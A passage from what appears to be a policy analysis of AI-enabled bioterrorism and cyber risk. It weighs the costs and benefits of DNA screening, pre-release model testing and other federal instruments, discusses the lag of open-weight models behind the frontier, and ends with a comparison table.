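| 0.3% (median) | $3 billion | 3.3% |
| 1% (upper quartile) | $10 billion | 1% |

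By the median forecaster's estimate of the risk, screening would justify its cost if it stopped just one attack or accident in 30, which seems achievable. By the estimates of the most skeptical quarter of the panel, it would cost more than it could save even if it worked perfectly. The disagreement is about the starting risk, not how well screening works, and the calculation can't settle it. A skeptic might still support screening because it also makes other crimes harder, or because an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people.

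*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives a more detailed estimate of the harm from one kind of attack, epidemics caused by individuals or very small groups. Righetti assumes that AI enables an additional 10% of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. He estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic would then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, a loss of about $100 billion. A measure that prevented 1% of that loss would be worth up to $1 billion a year.

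But Righetti's 90% range for the higher probability runs from 0.15% to 13%. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave a median probability of 0.6% and estimated about half as many additional deaths as he did. The Active Site trial also did not show that AI gives novices the ability his estimate assumes. Righetti also notes that two researchers on nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions with similar models, so the problem is not unique to AI.

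Costs are also uncertain, because nobody appears to have published comparable estimates for the main federal options. Some of the largest costs do not appear in any budget. For example, if a review delays a model's release by a month, hospitals and software companies lose a month of its benefits.

Analysts also have to avoid counting the same benefit twice. If two measures would each stop half of all attacks and work independently, together they stop three-quarters. Once the first is in place, the second adds only 25 percentage points, so it may not be worth its cost.

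### How long a control on American models lasts

A safeguard on GPT-6 Astra loses much of its value when someone publishes an equally capable model without safeguards. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the frontier overall. In July AISI estimated the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Representative Michael McCaul, who led the House war game, said China was "no longer months behind" in AI development, but he cited no measurement.

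The break-even calculation can include the lag. If a control on the best American models reduced the risk of the $1 trillion epidemic by 0.03 percentage points a year, it would be worth $300 million a year while it lasted. If open-weight models caught up after four months, the control would be worth only $100 million. If they took seven months, it would be worth $175 million.

Companies keep releasing better models, and controls on each new one can delay the next increase in attackers' abilities. These repeated delays are worth more if the danger grows gradually. But if it comes from one decisive step, such as the first model that enables novices to make a virus, the control only delays it by four to seven months.

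The average lag may also be misleading for a particular ability. An open-weight model could match frontier models in coding and still be far behind in virology, or the reverse. If open-weight developers catch up partly by copying the outputs of American models, delaying an American release would delay them too. If they progress independently, a 60-day review would use up half of a four-month lead.

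When open-weight models trail the best closed models by only a few months, testers cannot keep an ability out of attackers' hands for long, so the purpose of testing becomes to warn people that it is coming. If the best closed model passes a cyber test in June, defenders should expect an open-weight model to pass it between October and January. The warning is useful only if it reaches hospitals, software makers and DNA companies, so keeping the federal tests secret does more harm when the lag is short.

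Early access for defenders is also most useful in the first few months. In the earlier hypothetical case, partners used a new model to find a flaw, and a rural hospital installed the patch on day 110 and a water utility on day 160. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared on day 120, the hospital would already be patched, but the utility would be exposed for 40 days. With a seven-month lag, both would be patched before the model appeared, though attackers could still have studied the patch. CSIS urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences within the next few months, which is about the length of the lag.

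Controls on materials do not weaken when open-weight models improve, so they become more important as the lag between frontier and open-weight models shrinks. But they can take effect too late. The federal DNA screening policy takes 340 days to come fully into force, and open-weight models could move well past today's frontier in that time. Introducing the policy six months sooner might provide more protection than several extra weeks of model testing. The lag matters least for nuclear and radiological weapons, where materials are the main obstacle, and most for cyberattacks.

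### The instruments side by side

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the evidence about each instrument. "Low" cost means up to tens of millions of dollars a year for government and industry combined, "medium" means hundreds of millions, and "high" means billions. The last column rates the evidence that an instrument reduces harm, not just that it works as designed. For example, a test can accurately measure a model's hacking ability without preventing any attacks.

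| Instrument | Threats covered | Depends on developers' cooperation | Effect on open-weight models | Cost | Speed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | All five | Partly, for data on users | Can take them into account | Low | Months | Weak |
| Pre-release testing | All five, but the federal threshold is only for cyber | Yes | Little, unless the developer agrees to a test | Low | Weeks per model | Weak |
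| Early access and software repair | Cyber | Yes for access, no for repair | Leaves them fewer flaws to find | Medium to high | Days to months | Moderate |
| Information sharing and incident reporting | Mainly cyber | Largely | Little, because developers cannot see private use | Low | Hours to months | Moderate for cyber, weak for the rest |
| Existing legal powers | All five for punishing attackers, few for stopping releases | No | Almost none | Low | Days for an order, years in court | Weak |
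| Voluntary commitments and audits | Mainly cyber, biological and chemical | Entirely | Only on those that signatories publish | Low to medium | Months | None yet |
| Mandatory verification or review | Cyber and most or all CBRN threats, depending on the bill | Less, because the law compels it | Only on those from developers subject to US law | Medium | A year or more | None yet |
| Controls on materials | All except cyber | No | Work whichever model an attacker uses | Medium | Months to years | Moderate |
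| Emergency response and recovery | All five | Little | Work whichever model an attacker uses | High | Years to build, hours to days to use | Strong for ordinary disasters, untested for simultaneous AI-enabled attacks |
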